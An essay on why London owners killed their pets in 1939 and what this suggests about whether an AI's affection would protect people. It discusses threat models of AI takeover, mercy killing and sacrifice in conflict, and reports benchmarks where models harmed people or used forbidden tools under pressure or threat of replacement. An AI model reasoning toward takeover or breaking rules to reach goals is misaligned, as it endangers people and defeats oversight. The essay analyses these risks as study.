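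| Britain and United States, 2022–26 | Actual | Rising | Crowded shelters | Charity appeals | Owners | More reports in Britain, slightly fewer American intakes |
| New Orleans, 2005 | Both | Danger to life | Few places | Rescuers refused pets | Owners and rescuers | Some owners stayed, up to 50,000 pets stranded |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Both | High near the front | Open borders, some help abroad | Relaxed import rules | Owners and evacuation crews | Many taken, many left, no count |

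### Which differences mattered

In Germany and Japan the state overrode pet owners, so the deaths there are weak evidence of how strong the owners' affection was. Among the places where owners mostly made the decision themselves, London, Paris and Leningrad had the heaviest losses.

What owners had to give up to keep a pet explains the extremes fairly well. A Leningrader who fed a cat properly had no bread left, and hardly any attachment could survive that. In the recessions owners had to give up far less, and most kept their pets. But this does not explain London, where owners who were staying at home could feed a cat as easily on 5 September as they had in August.

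Expecting hardship does not by itself explain the London cull either. In the spring of 2020 millions of Americans expected to lose their jobs, yet they gave up fewer pets than usual. They mostly feared for themselves, though, whereas Londoners also expected their animals to suffer. What owners expect to happen to the animal probably matters more than whether the hardship has arrived. This fits what happened in London a year later, when the bombing came and most owners who still had pets kept them, since they could see how the animals coped. Those owners were, however, a more devoted group by then. Expecting the worst was also not always enough to make owners give up their pets, since most had agreed to wait during the Munich crisis.

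It is much harder to say how far another home, official advice or changed attitudes to pets saved animals, because the three tend to occur together. Refugees leaving Ukraine in 2022 generally had all three, and Londoners leaving home in 1939 had little of any, so comparing the two groups cannot show which of the three mattered.

The evidence on official advice also conflicts. Staff at Battersea persuaded some owners to take their animals home. But Heath and Linnabary write that American officials have sometimes wrongly told people to leave pets behind in disasters, and that research found this advice had no large effect on what owners did. Perhaps owners are more easily persuaded in person at a clinic than by a public announcement.

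Twelve cases are too few to settle such questions. Even if each of the five circumstances in the table had only two values, they could combine in 32 ways. The table also includes only cases that people wrote about, and a town whose owners quietly kept their cats through a war would have left little for historians to find. The table is enough to reject the idea that people discard their pets whenever times are hard, but it cannot show how much each circumstance contributed.

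### A simple model of the owner's choice

Simple arithmetic can illustrate how affection itself could have led owners in London to kill their pets, though nobody has measured the quantities involved.

Suppose an owner's score for keeping a pet is b + a × w − c, where b is the benefit of the animal's company, a is the strength of the owner's affection, w is the welfare the owner expects the animal to have, and c is the cost of keeping it. A negative w means the owner expects a life worse than death. Killing the animal scores zero, so the owner keeps it if the score is above zero.

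Suppose b is 2, c is 0.5, and the owner expects the pet to be miserable, so w is −1. A mildly fond owner (a = 1) scores 2 − 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and keeps the pet, while a devoted owner (a = 3) scores 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5 and the pet dies. If both expect the pet to have a good life (w = +1), they score +2.5 and +4.5, and both keep it.

Stronger affection makes killing more likely here because it multiplies the forecast, including any error in it. With these numbers, the mildly fond owner kills the pet only if w falls below −1.5, while the devoted owner does so if w falls below −0.5, so a smaller error can lead her to kill her pet.

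Affection has the opposite effect when the animal has good prospects but is expensive to keep. If c rises to 4 and w is +1, the mildly fond owner scores −1 and the devoted one +1, so only the devoted owner keeps the pet. An owner who loses a job in a recession is in roughly this situation. If c rises to 10, as it might in a famine, neither owner keeps the animal.

If somebody offers the pet another home, where the owner expects its welfare to be +0.5, the owner who accepts gives up its company but no longer bears the cost, so giving it away scores a × 0.5. When w at home is −1, the devoted owner scores +1.5 for giving the pet away, −1.5 for keeping it and zero for killing it, so she gives it away. The mildly fond owner scores +0.5 whether she keeps it or gives it away, so she doesn't kill it.

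The offer of a new home helps only if the owner believes the pet would be happy there. The Londoner who had his cat Lulu put down apparently expected Lulu to be unhappy with anyone else. For him, w was negative in every home he could imagine, so an offer from a stranger might have changed nothing.

### What a right to life changes

A fine for killing a healthy pet would lower the score for killing, but a devoted enough owner could still prefer killing. For the earlier owner with a = 3, who expects misery and has no other home to offer, keeping the pet scores −1.5. If the fine lowers the score for killing from zero to −1, she still kills. A fine worth 2 would stop her, but it would not stop an owner with a = 4, for whom keeping scores −2.5.

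A right to life rules out killing the pet. The owner may still score −1.5 for keeping it and wish she could have it put down, but neither love nor fear gives her that option. Regan's objection that kindness cannot replace a claim matters in practice here, because the right protects the pet from an owner who would kill it out of kindness as well as from one who is indifferent to it.

For an owner willing to break the law, an animal's legal right not to be killed only adds another penalty. But the Londoners in the queues wanted a clinic to kill their pets, and many would probably have taken them home if every clinic had been obliged to refuse. Such a right does not by itself provide a pet with food or somewhere to live.

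An absolute right would also force some animals to live on in incurable pain. The obvious exception is for an animal that a vet judges to be already suffering badly. A right with this exception would still have ruled out most of the killings of September 1939, because the suffering was only expected.

Some owners adopt a partial rule of this kind themselves. *In sickness and health*, an interview study of people whose cats had diabetes, quotes Julia, who had promised her cat never to have him put down because of her "finances or my energy". In the model, she has ruled out killing him because of c. She still allowed it if his welfare became bad enough, and said she did not know whether death would be a relief to him. Her promise would protect a cat in a recession, but it might not have protected one in London in 1939, because an owner there could sincerely believe that death was best for the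 animal.

### Do more attached owners keep their pets?

The model implies that stronger attachment protects a pet in ordinary hardship but endangers it when the owner expects misery. Researchers have often studied ordinary hardship, with mixed results.

In the summer of 2010, Kwan and Bain surveyed 80 people giving up dogs at shelters and 49 owners at vaccination clinics in Sacramento (*Owner Attachment and Problem Behaviors Related to Relinquishment and Training Techniques*, 2013). They measured attachment with the Lexington scale, a questionnaire with statements such as "My pet means more to me than any of my friends". People giving up a dog averaged 2.88 and the clinic owners 3.14, a statistically significant difference.

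The study probably exaggerates the gap. Kwan and Bain left out owners who had brought a dog to be put down for medical reasons, and did not approach some who were visibly upset. These owners may have been among the most attached to their dogs. Without the medical cases, the study also cannot show whether affection leads to mercy killing.

A survey in a poor part of Los Angeles, which Rah and Choi cite on cost, had different results. *Risk Factors for Dog Relinquishment to a Los Angeles Municipal Animal Shelter* (Dolan, Scotto and colleagues, 2015) compared 166 people who were about to give up a dog with 125 who had brought one to a free or cheap neutering service. Of those giving up a dog, 67.5% strongly agreed that they were attached to it, slightly more than the 64.8% in the comparison group. But 19% were neutral, compared with 8% in the comparison group. Weak attachment seems to have raised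 the risk of giving up a dog, but many strongly attached owners were giving up theirs too.

The two groups differed more clearly in stress. On a six-point scale, 46% of the people giving up a dog rated the recent stress in their home at four or more, compared with 18% of the others. When the interviewers offered help with keeping the dog, 88% chose to look into it, which people who had stopped caring would have had little reason to do. Dolan and colleagues did not find out how many of these dogs stayed at home.

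The two surveys may differ because the owners had different problems. In Sacramento, 65% of owners said the dog's behaviour had influenced their decision to give it up, and a dog that bites people is harder to love. In Los Angeles, the main problem was money. Both surveys also measured attachment when owners were giving up the dog, and some may have detached themselves by then. Dolan and colleagues mention earlier interviews in which owners grieved before they surrendered a pet.

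Evacuations provide stronger evidence that attachment protects pets. *Risk factors for pet evacuation failure after a slow-onset disaster* compared 102 households that took their pets when they fled a flood with 101 that did not, and found that less attached owners were more likely to leave their pets behind. Heath and Linnabary conclude from such research that weak bonds are the main reason people leave pets. But some of the other signs they use to identify a weak bond, such as no vet visit in the past year, could equally be signs of poverty.

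People also left animals behind because they underestimated the danger. After a chemical spill in Wisconsin, 122 of 241 households left without their pets, according to *Epidemiologic features of pet evacuation failure in a rapid-onset disaster* (2001). This was most common among those who thought the area was safe for animals, and 98 of the 122 later tried to rescue theirs. Londoners had put their animals at risk by overestimating the danger.

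Fondness and commitment may also have different effects. In a study of Hurricane Ike summarised by Faunalytics, owners more committed to their pets were less likely to evacuate, but their level of attachment did not predict whether they evacuated. The study had only 120 usable replies. A committed owner may have decided in advance never to leave the animal behind, which is closer to following a rule than to having a higher a.

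Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 444 mostly young people in China for *From bond to guardianship*. They found that people with a stronger bond to their pet tended to feel more responsible for it (correlation 0.54). But the bond had almost no relation to whether people thought an expensive illness or a move could justify giving a pet up (−0.08, not statistically significant). People can apparently love a pet, feel responsible for it and still make exceptions for hard circumstances. The survey measured only attitudes, and 44% of the respondents mainly kept animals other than cats and dogs, such as fish or birds.

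In *Psychological Correlates of Attitudes toward Pet Relinquishment and of Actual Pet Relinquishment*, Jacobetty, Lopes and colleagues (2019) asked 504 Portuguese speakers about their behaviour as well as their attitudes. Those who had given up a pet were more likely to agree that circumstances can force people to do so, but no more likely to deny having a duty to their animals. Some may have adopted the excuse after giving up the pet. Hardly anybody denied the duty, so any effect of denying it would have been difficult to detect.

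Far less research covers owners who expect an animal to suffer, and most of it concerns pets that are already ill. It suggests that affection often delays euthanasia. Kiss, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing Decision-Making in Companion Animal Euthanasia*, surveyed 228 people who had taken part in a decision to put down a pet. Attachment had influenced 69% of them, and money only 4%. The survey did not ask whether attachment had brought the decision forward or put it off, but Kiss and colleagues think it may cause delay. Several cat owners in *What Would You Do?* admitted that they had waited too long. *Ethical Challenges Posed by Advanced Veterinary Care in Companion Animal Veterinary Practice* cites James Serpell, a pioneer in research on people's bonds with pets, who argues that strong attachment can lead owners to prolong the life of a dying animal in pain.

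This evidence counts against the model in its simplest form. But owners may be too hopeful, in which case the formula could still be right and their w too high. *What Would You Do?* found that a deep bond and a gradual decline often kept people from seeing their cat's condition. Londoners in 1939 had no such decline to watch and could only imagine a catastrophe.

The model also leaves out the grief and guilt of killing a pet, which presumably increase with affection. Suppose these lower the score for killing by 1.5 for each unit of a. For the devoted owner who expects w to be −1, killing now scores −4.5 and keeping still scores −1.5, so she keeps the animal. If she expects w to be −2.5, keeping scores −6 and she kills it. The mildly fond owner scores −1 for keeping and −1.5 for killing, so she keeps her pet too. With this change, affection usually keeps animals alive and leads to killing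 only when the owner expects something terrible.

Klemperer's cat and Lulu show that fond owners sometimes kill a pet because they fear for its future, but no study appears to have measured whether the fondest owners are the most likely to do so. Researchers could study this without waiting for a war by measuring owners' attachment, asking them to imagine an evacuation, and randomly varying how bad the animal's prospects are and whether someone else will take it. If the model is right, the most attached owners should be the least likely to choose euthanasia when the prospects are mild and the most likely when they are dreadful, and the offer of a good home should remove most of the difference. Owners' answers to a questionnaire may differ from what they would do in a real evacuation.

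## Would an AI's affection for people protect them?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses the remark to open an argument against building such machines at all.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is more hopeful. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any smart AI that pursues goals to try to stay alive and gain more control. He argues that people will not be able to dominate such a system, so they need it to care about them. The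 only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

Hinton has repeated the idea throughout 2026. In Toronto that spring, he said that AIs must care more about people than about themselves, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). In September, he said that AIs are currently concerned mainly with achieving whatever goal people give them, rather than with people's well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October, at a science festival in Tenerife, he contrasted a tiger cub that grows up and eats its owners with a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby (ABC Color, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). A month later, he told Channel 4 News that people were putting far too little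 effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied in 2025 that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of his own idea (TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*). LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, which he compares to instincts in animals (The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). The two men agree less than LeCun suggests. Hinton thinks that keeping a superintelligence submissive will not work, and he worries about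 an AI that puts its assigned goal first. If LeCun's guardrails held, people would not need the AI's affection, because it could not disobey them.

### The argument from the pet cases

The history of pets gives a reason to doubt that an AI's care would be enough. The argument has four premises:

1. People facing a superintelligence would have little bargaining power.
2. Their safety would then depend mainly on whether it cared about them.
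3. Care of that kind has given way under pressure, as it did in London in 1939.
4. A superintelligence would face pressures too, such as rivals, scarce resources or the threat of being shut down.

If these are all true, people could not safely rely on a superintelligence's care alone. This doesn't mean that a caring AI would probably kill anyone. In the American and Spanish recessions, owners' affection was usually enough to protect their pets, and a dozen episodes with human owners are no basis for estimating how likely a machine is to behave the same way. But the episodes do show that sincere affection is compatible with killing, since many of the Londoners in the queues were fond of their cats.

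### Power that pets never had

Unlike dogs, which had no say in the laws about them, people can pass laws about AI before a superintelligence exists. They also build AI systems, choose what to train them for and own the buildings they run in. They could also give AIs a reason to keep the peace. The philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed by Rob Wiblin, proposes training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them. A cautious AI with savings might prefer a modest, safe income to a gamble on taking everything.

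This is a good objection, because contracts would give people a protection that does not depend on affection. But it is strongest for AIs that could lose a fight with people. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) that trade would not protect people for long, because a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with them once it could turn the matter in their bodies into better trading partners. A legal system might survive after people lost their power if AIs needed it to settle their own disputes. But as Regan warned, a group with the power to enforce a contract can leave everybody else out of it. The Nazi government, for example, was strong enough to take away the full legal rights that Germany's Jews had held.

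A little power may even endanger the people who have it. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, so the first has a reason to get rid of those people. Similarly, a dog that can bite has some power over its owner, and owners sometimes have dogs put down for biting. A commenter on Soares's post replies that an AI would need very little of its resources to put superintelligent guards on every person, so it would not need to kill anyone to prevent a rival. This is plausible for an AI firmly in control, but people living under such guards would have no bargaining power left.

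An AI might also spare people for reasons unrelated to whether it cares about them or how strong they are. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests that in worlds where people stay in control, they could create simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had won could not be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might be kind just in case. Soares finds such arguments fairly implausible, and it would be reckless to depend on them.

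People can still decide whether to build a superintelligence and on what terms, which is a reason to act before one exists. Their present power gives much less reason to think they would keep any power afterwards.

### Could an AI's care be steadier than an owner's?

In 1939, pet owners' affection competed with their fears for themselves and their children, and with the belief that a pet was a luxury. A developer could in principle build an AI without those competing motives. If the AI cared more about people than about itself, as Hinton wants, even the threat of being shut down would not turn it against them.

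Such an AI would still have to keep its care for people as it changed in other ways. At the Tenerife festival, Hinton asked whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He had earlier said in Las Vegas that most AI mothers would not want to lose their maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die" (Rogelberg). The reasoning is that an AI judges a proposed change by its current goals. If it wants people to live, it will foresee that a version of itself without that wish might let them die, and will reject the change.

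This is a good argument about changes that the AI chooses and understands, but it doesn't cover further training, a thief who copies the system and strips out its care, or a gradual shift in what the AI takes "caring for people" to mean. An AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way will also defend that, which makes early mistakes permanent. Hinton said only that "most" of the AI mothers would keep the instinct, and he relies on them to protect people from the rest. That could work if the caring AIs are stronger, but an AI that devotes no resources to looking after people may have an advantage in a fight.

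London's owners also made their decisions separately, and roughly a quarter of the city's cats and dogs died. Suppose instead that one system had made a single decision for all the animals, with the same one-in-four chance of choosing death. The average number of deaths would have been the same, but there would have been a one-in-four chance of losing every animal. Copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistakes everywhere at once. Using many different AIs would reduce this danger but create rivals.

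### An AI under pressure

The main problem in the London pet cull was a bad forecast rather than panic. The fact that a superintelligence has no adrenaline and need not panic is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

An AI can also face these pressures without feeling anything like fear. If it is trying to cure a disease and somebody is about to switch it off, it can work out that the cure will not happen unless it stops them. Hinton told Channel 4 News that there is "a real problem" if an AI sees people as an obstacle to what it wants (Kennedy). Good intentions do not fully remove this problem. In September, he said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people out of the way only when it had to, but would often take control from them simply to get things done (Ma).

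Whether affection would protect people, then, depends heavily on how much an AI would have to give up to keep them alive. A starving Leningrader had no food to spare for a cat. A superintelligence with the resources of a solar system might need only a trivial share of them to spare humanity, in which case even faint affection could be enough.

### Is a little care enough?

In his post, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them, because plants, animals and human bodies contain energy it could use, and because it might dismantle or enclose the sun, which would freeze the Earth. It would not have to choose between the sun and the Earth's living things. He answers the objection that people have not wiped out horses by saying that the horse population fell sharply after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses survive because some people like them. He agrees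 that an AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but says nobody knows how to build one.

Christiano replied that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference about people would decide what the AI did with them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care about people at all.

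Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, rather than 99%. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs, in which a delay of a few days could decide which of them got most of the resources. Weaker AIs might also kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats or because they had no other way to stop people from fighting back.

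An AI that would spare people in peacetime might sacrifice them in a conflict, even if it remained just as fond of them. As a made-up example, suppose an AI values humanity's survival as much as a millionth of all the resources it could ever obtain. In peacetime, sparing people uses a billionth of those resources, so the AI values their survival a thousand times more than what it gives up. Now suppose it is fighting an equally powerful rival for all of those resources, and sparing people reduces its chance of winning by one in 10,000. Its expected loss is then a ten-thousandth of the resources, a hundred times more than the value it places on people's survival.

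Soares answered that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the danger from rivals would be brief, and a little care would be more likely to be enough to protect people. If Christiano is right about conflict, many people may die before the fighting ends, and a little care would mainly protect the survivors.

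Christiano's argument about the resources needed to spare people is stronger than Soares's. Soares's point about energy explains what a wholly indifferent AI would do, but it cannot show that an AI would be wholly indifferent, and he acknowledged that the post did not try to. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He mainly disagreed with Christiano about whether that something would be people.

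### Care for something other than actual people

Soares would not say humanity had survived if an AI replaced it with an "optimized" facsimile. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up changing it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI's preferences would affect one another. An AI that wanted to preserve people would probably also want to change them, just as conservationists might eliminate mosquitoes that kill children. Even a wish for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count every animal as a person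 and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

In a parable Soares wrote in 2023, an AI burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training (Soares, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*). The puppets are complex and no two say the same things, but nobody is there to enjoy the show.

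In a milder example, people who love dogs have bred pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Their affection was real, but it was partly for a certain look. An owner can also love having a puppy and lose interest when it grows up.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their cases examples rather than predictions, and a long list of ways care could go wrong doesn't show that it usually would. An AI that understood people well would know that they don't want to be edited or turned into puppets, and one that cared about their wishes would ask them first. But the list does show that "the AI cares about us" is too vague to be reassuring. Owners share hunger, pain and fear with their dogs, which helps them guess what a dog wants. A superintelligence might understand people far better than owners understand dogs and still have no reason of its own to give people what they want.

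### Are parents a better comparison?

Hinton chose mothers over pet owners as a model for how AI should care about people. The evidence partly supports him, since parents in besieged Leningrad and in Britain in 1939 generally protected their children far better than owners protected their pets. An AI as devoted to people as typical parents are to their children would be much safer than one as fond of people as typical owners are of their pets.

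A parent's devotion has causes that an AI would lack. Hinton himself says that evolution "put a huge amount of work" into letting the baby control the mother (TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*). The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) cites his criticism and adds that a machine that simulates caring might stop when its incentives change. Nobody can simply copy a mother's instincts into software, but Thagard's objection doesn't show that an AI needs hormones to protect people reliably.

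Parents also have less power than the comparison suggests. If a mother harms her baby, the police, neighbours or relatives may intervene. Only other AIs may have the power to intervene against a superintelligence. In this respect people would be more like pets in 1939 than like children.

Babies also grow up, and most parents want them to. Within about twenty years a child can leave home, and may later have to look after the parent. People would presumably always be weaker than a superintelligence. BetaKit reports that Hinton showed a slide in Toronto describing a maternal AI as wanting people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". That would make people more like well-loved dogs than growing children, since they would depend for life on a guardian that hoped they would be happy within their limits.

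Hinton has also said that he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". Boran considers this sexist because it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women, and she prefers governance and accountability. She cites the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who has publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Boran is right that the metaphor makes a hard engineering problem sound easier than it is. But if Hinton is correct that nobody could fire a superintelligence, rules for holding it to account have to take effect before anyone builds it.

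### Killing people out of kindness

An AI might kill people out of mercy, as many owners killed their pets in 1939. The debate about slight care mostly leaves out this danger. Stronger affection could make it more likely, as it did in the simple model of an owner's choice. If an AI cared more about people than about itself, as Hinton demands, it would have no selfish reasons to harm them, but it might still kill them out of mercy.

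An AI that wants people to have good lives might decide that a painless death now is kinder if it becomes convinced that a war or an engineered plague will leave most of them in agony for years. It could also reach that conclusion without any disaster if it judged ordinary human lives miserable by its own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about mosquitoes and parasites suggests how this might happen, since many kind people would like to end the suffering of wild animals without consulting them.

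There are good reasons to think a superintelligence would be less prone to this than Londoners were. It should forecast better than they did, and it would have more options, much as the evacuation trains gave parents a way to protect their children without killing them. For example, if it could cure the plague, it would have no reason to kill the patients. Hinton gives the example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they would have a better world to live in (Ma).

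People can also say what they want, whereas a cat in 1939 could not tell its owner that it would rather risk the bombs than be killed. If an AI asked them, most people would say they wanted to live, but their answer would protect them only if the AI gave it more weight than its own estimate of their welfare. Owners and parents often overrule those they look after "for their own good", and a superintelligence would have unusually strong grounds for thinking it knew better.

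The danger is therefore probably greatest with AIs that can kill many people but cannot rescue them or forecast well. A rule against killing anyone who has not asked to die would address this danger more directly than stronger affection would. Researchers can test how far current models treat such rules as binding.

### Sparrow: safe but unfree

Sparrow thinks people should not want to live under an AI's care even if that care never failed. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A democratic government can tax its citizens without dominating them, because they can contest the decision and, if necessary, remove the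 government.

Domination depends on what the powerful party can do, even if it never does it, so a slave with a gentle master is still a slave. Sparrow therefore holds that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", and that a friendly superintelligence would be a benevolent dictator. Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow argues that people who depended on a superintelligence's goodwill would fail this test because they would always have a reason to please it.

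Sparrow considers two ways people might remain free under a superintelligent AI. The first is for the AI to ask people what they want and do it. He replies that they would be free only if they could stop the AI when it ignored them, and nobody in the debate expects people to be able to stop a superintelligence. The second is for developers to guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people. He replies that people would still be subject to its will, because it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, or that a system with its desires locked in would still be a genuine agent. Locking in its desires would also be risky, because its fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong.

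Sparrow's objection to a guaranteed friendly AI goes too far. If the AI's design guarantees that it will never want to harm anyone, "it could if it wanted to" describes a situation that cannot arise. Sparrow admits that this case pushes the theory to its limits. His argument is much stronger against any AI that developers could realistically build, because nobody could be certain of its motives, and people would have to plan their lives around the chance of it changing its mind.

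Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, describes a similar loss without a dictator. His two dogs, Molly and Pippa, have good food, healthcare and affection, but their ancestors were wolves that hunted and took risks. He fears that people will gradually give up their independence because each new service is comfortable. He describes the lives of several animals as possible futures with AI and asks his audience which they would choose. A cat, for example, lives with people but can refuse them and go out through the flap at night. This is an improvement on a dog's life, but the owner can lock the flap, so on Pettit's view the cat is dominated too. Jones recommends "re-wilding" people, meaning restoring their capacity to choose, even when their choices are inefficient.

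One reply to Sparrow is that being safe and unfree may still be better than the alternatives. Most people would rather live under a kind dictator than die, and Sparrow grants that "there might be some circumstances" in which people should agree to become an AI's pet. A superintelligence that obeyed a few people would put everyone else under the power of those few, who might be less kind than a well-made AI. A being that can cure diseases and prevent wars might also be worth some loss of freedom, particularly to people who are dying of those diseases or already live under a human dictator.

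How good this reply is depends on the alternatives. Sparrow proposes that people reconsider whether to research AI at all. If they can avoid building a superintelligence, they can keep their freedom without facing an indifferent machine, and a comparison with extinction is of little use. Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but he also argues that more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful. If it is inevitable, Sparrow is wrong to call work on friendly AI "a distraction", because people's survival would depend largely on an AI's motives.

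## How current AI models weigh harm to people against their goals

Researchers can test how today's models act when protecting people means failing at an assigned task, though nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would care about people as Hinton hopes. In these tests, many models have harmed people or broken safety rules to reach a goal, and pressure has usually made this more common.

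### People and furniture

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models 2,440 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, a model managing a farm must choose between meeting the farm's target, which will probably injure some workers slightly, and keeping the workers safe but missing the target.

In 1,012 of the dilemmas, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. These controls test whether a model spares the farm workers only because it avoids any option that sounds damaging. A model that weighs people's welfare should protect the workers but accept damage to the furniture. Simhi and colleagues also repeated the test after telling the models that only the goal mattered.

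| Model | Spared people | Spared people when told only the goal mattered | Accepted damage to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 90% | 13% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 87% | 76% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 9% | 97% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 21% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7% | 1% | 98% |

Claude Sonnet 4 spared people most often, but it also failed to choose the goal in 87% of the cases where only objects were at risk, so it hardly distinguished between people and objects. GPT-4o harmed people much more often but distinguished more sharply, sparing people in 44% of cases and objects in about 3%.

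Simhi and colleagues count excessive caution, such as sparing too many chairs, as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on their combined score with 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gets only 23%. This is a reasonable way to rank managers, but anyone a model could harm would be safer with Claude Sonnet 4, since this kind of caution doesn't injure people.

The models that chose harm could still identify it. When Simhi and colleagues asked them which option was worse for people, their ratings were close to those of human volunteers. All the models became more careful as the share of people at risk rose. Several, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose harm more often when the benefit was larger.

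Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured this kind of trade-off in an older model, Qwen2.5-32B. They had it compare goals by importance and harms by severity, and used its answers to place each goal and harm on a scale. They then made it choose between causing a harm and losing a goal. Adding the effects of the two scales predicted over half of the variation in choices left out of the calculation. If that pattern held without limit, a sufficiently important goal would outweigh any harm, as it would in the simple model of a pet owner's choice.

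### Raising the pressure step by step

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and work through a task in many steps. Each agent had two simulated tools for its task, a safe one and a dangerous one that involved, for example, a cyberattack or a biological hazard. The instructions forbade the dangerous tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so the agent could finish the task only by using the forbidden one.

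The agent then received up to twelve messages that put it under growing pressure. In one version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders became more senior, from an automated system up to board members. In other versions, the agent lost computing power, was threatened with replacement or was offered more influence. The figures below show how often agents used the dangerous tool.

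| Model | No pressure | With rising pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

The models' good behaviour without pressure did not reliably predict how they would behave under it. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each used the dangerous tool in about 4% of runs without pressure, but in 12%, 46% and 78% of runs with it, respectively. Similarly, nobody watching Londoners walk their dogs in July 1939 could have predicted which owners would queue at a clinic in September to have them put down.

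The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of pressure. A run counted as a failure if the agent used the dangerous tool even once, and the runs with pressure could last thirteen rounds instead of one. Agents under pressure therefore had many more chances to fail, and more time to learn that the safe tool didn't work. A baseline with twelve neutral messages in place of the pressure messages would have been better.

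Sehwag and colleagues also asked these agents whether they were allowed to use the dangerous tool, and the agents correctly answered no in more than 99% of scenarios.

### Models from 2026

The newest test of this kind, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 publicly downloadable models ordinary office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. The rules protected such things as the records of people who had withdrawn from a study. When the rule appeared in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the researchers told the models to keep going until they finished and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early.

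Lee and colleagues included neutral messages, which PropensityBench lacked. These messages arrived whenever an agent stopped but did not tell it to continue, and they made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons. The instruction to finish therefore seems to have caused most of the increase. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the rules in documents, while gpt-oss-120b broke 90%.

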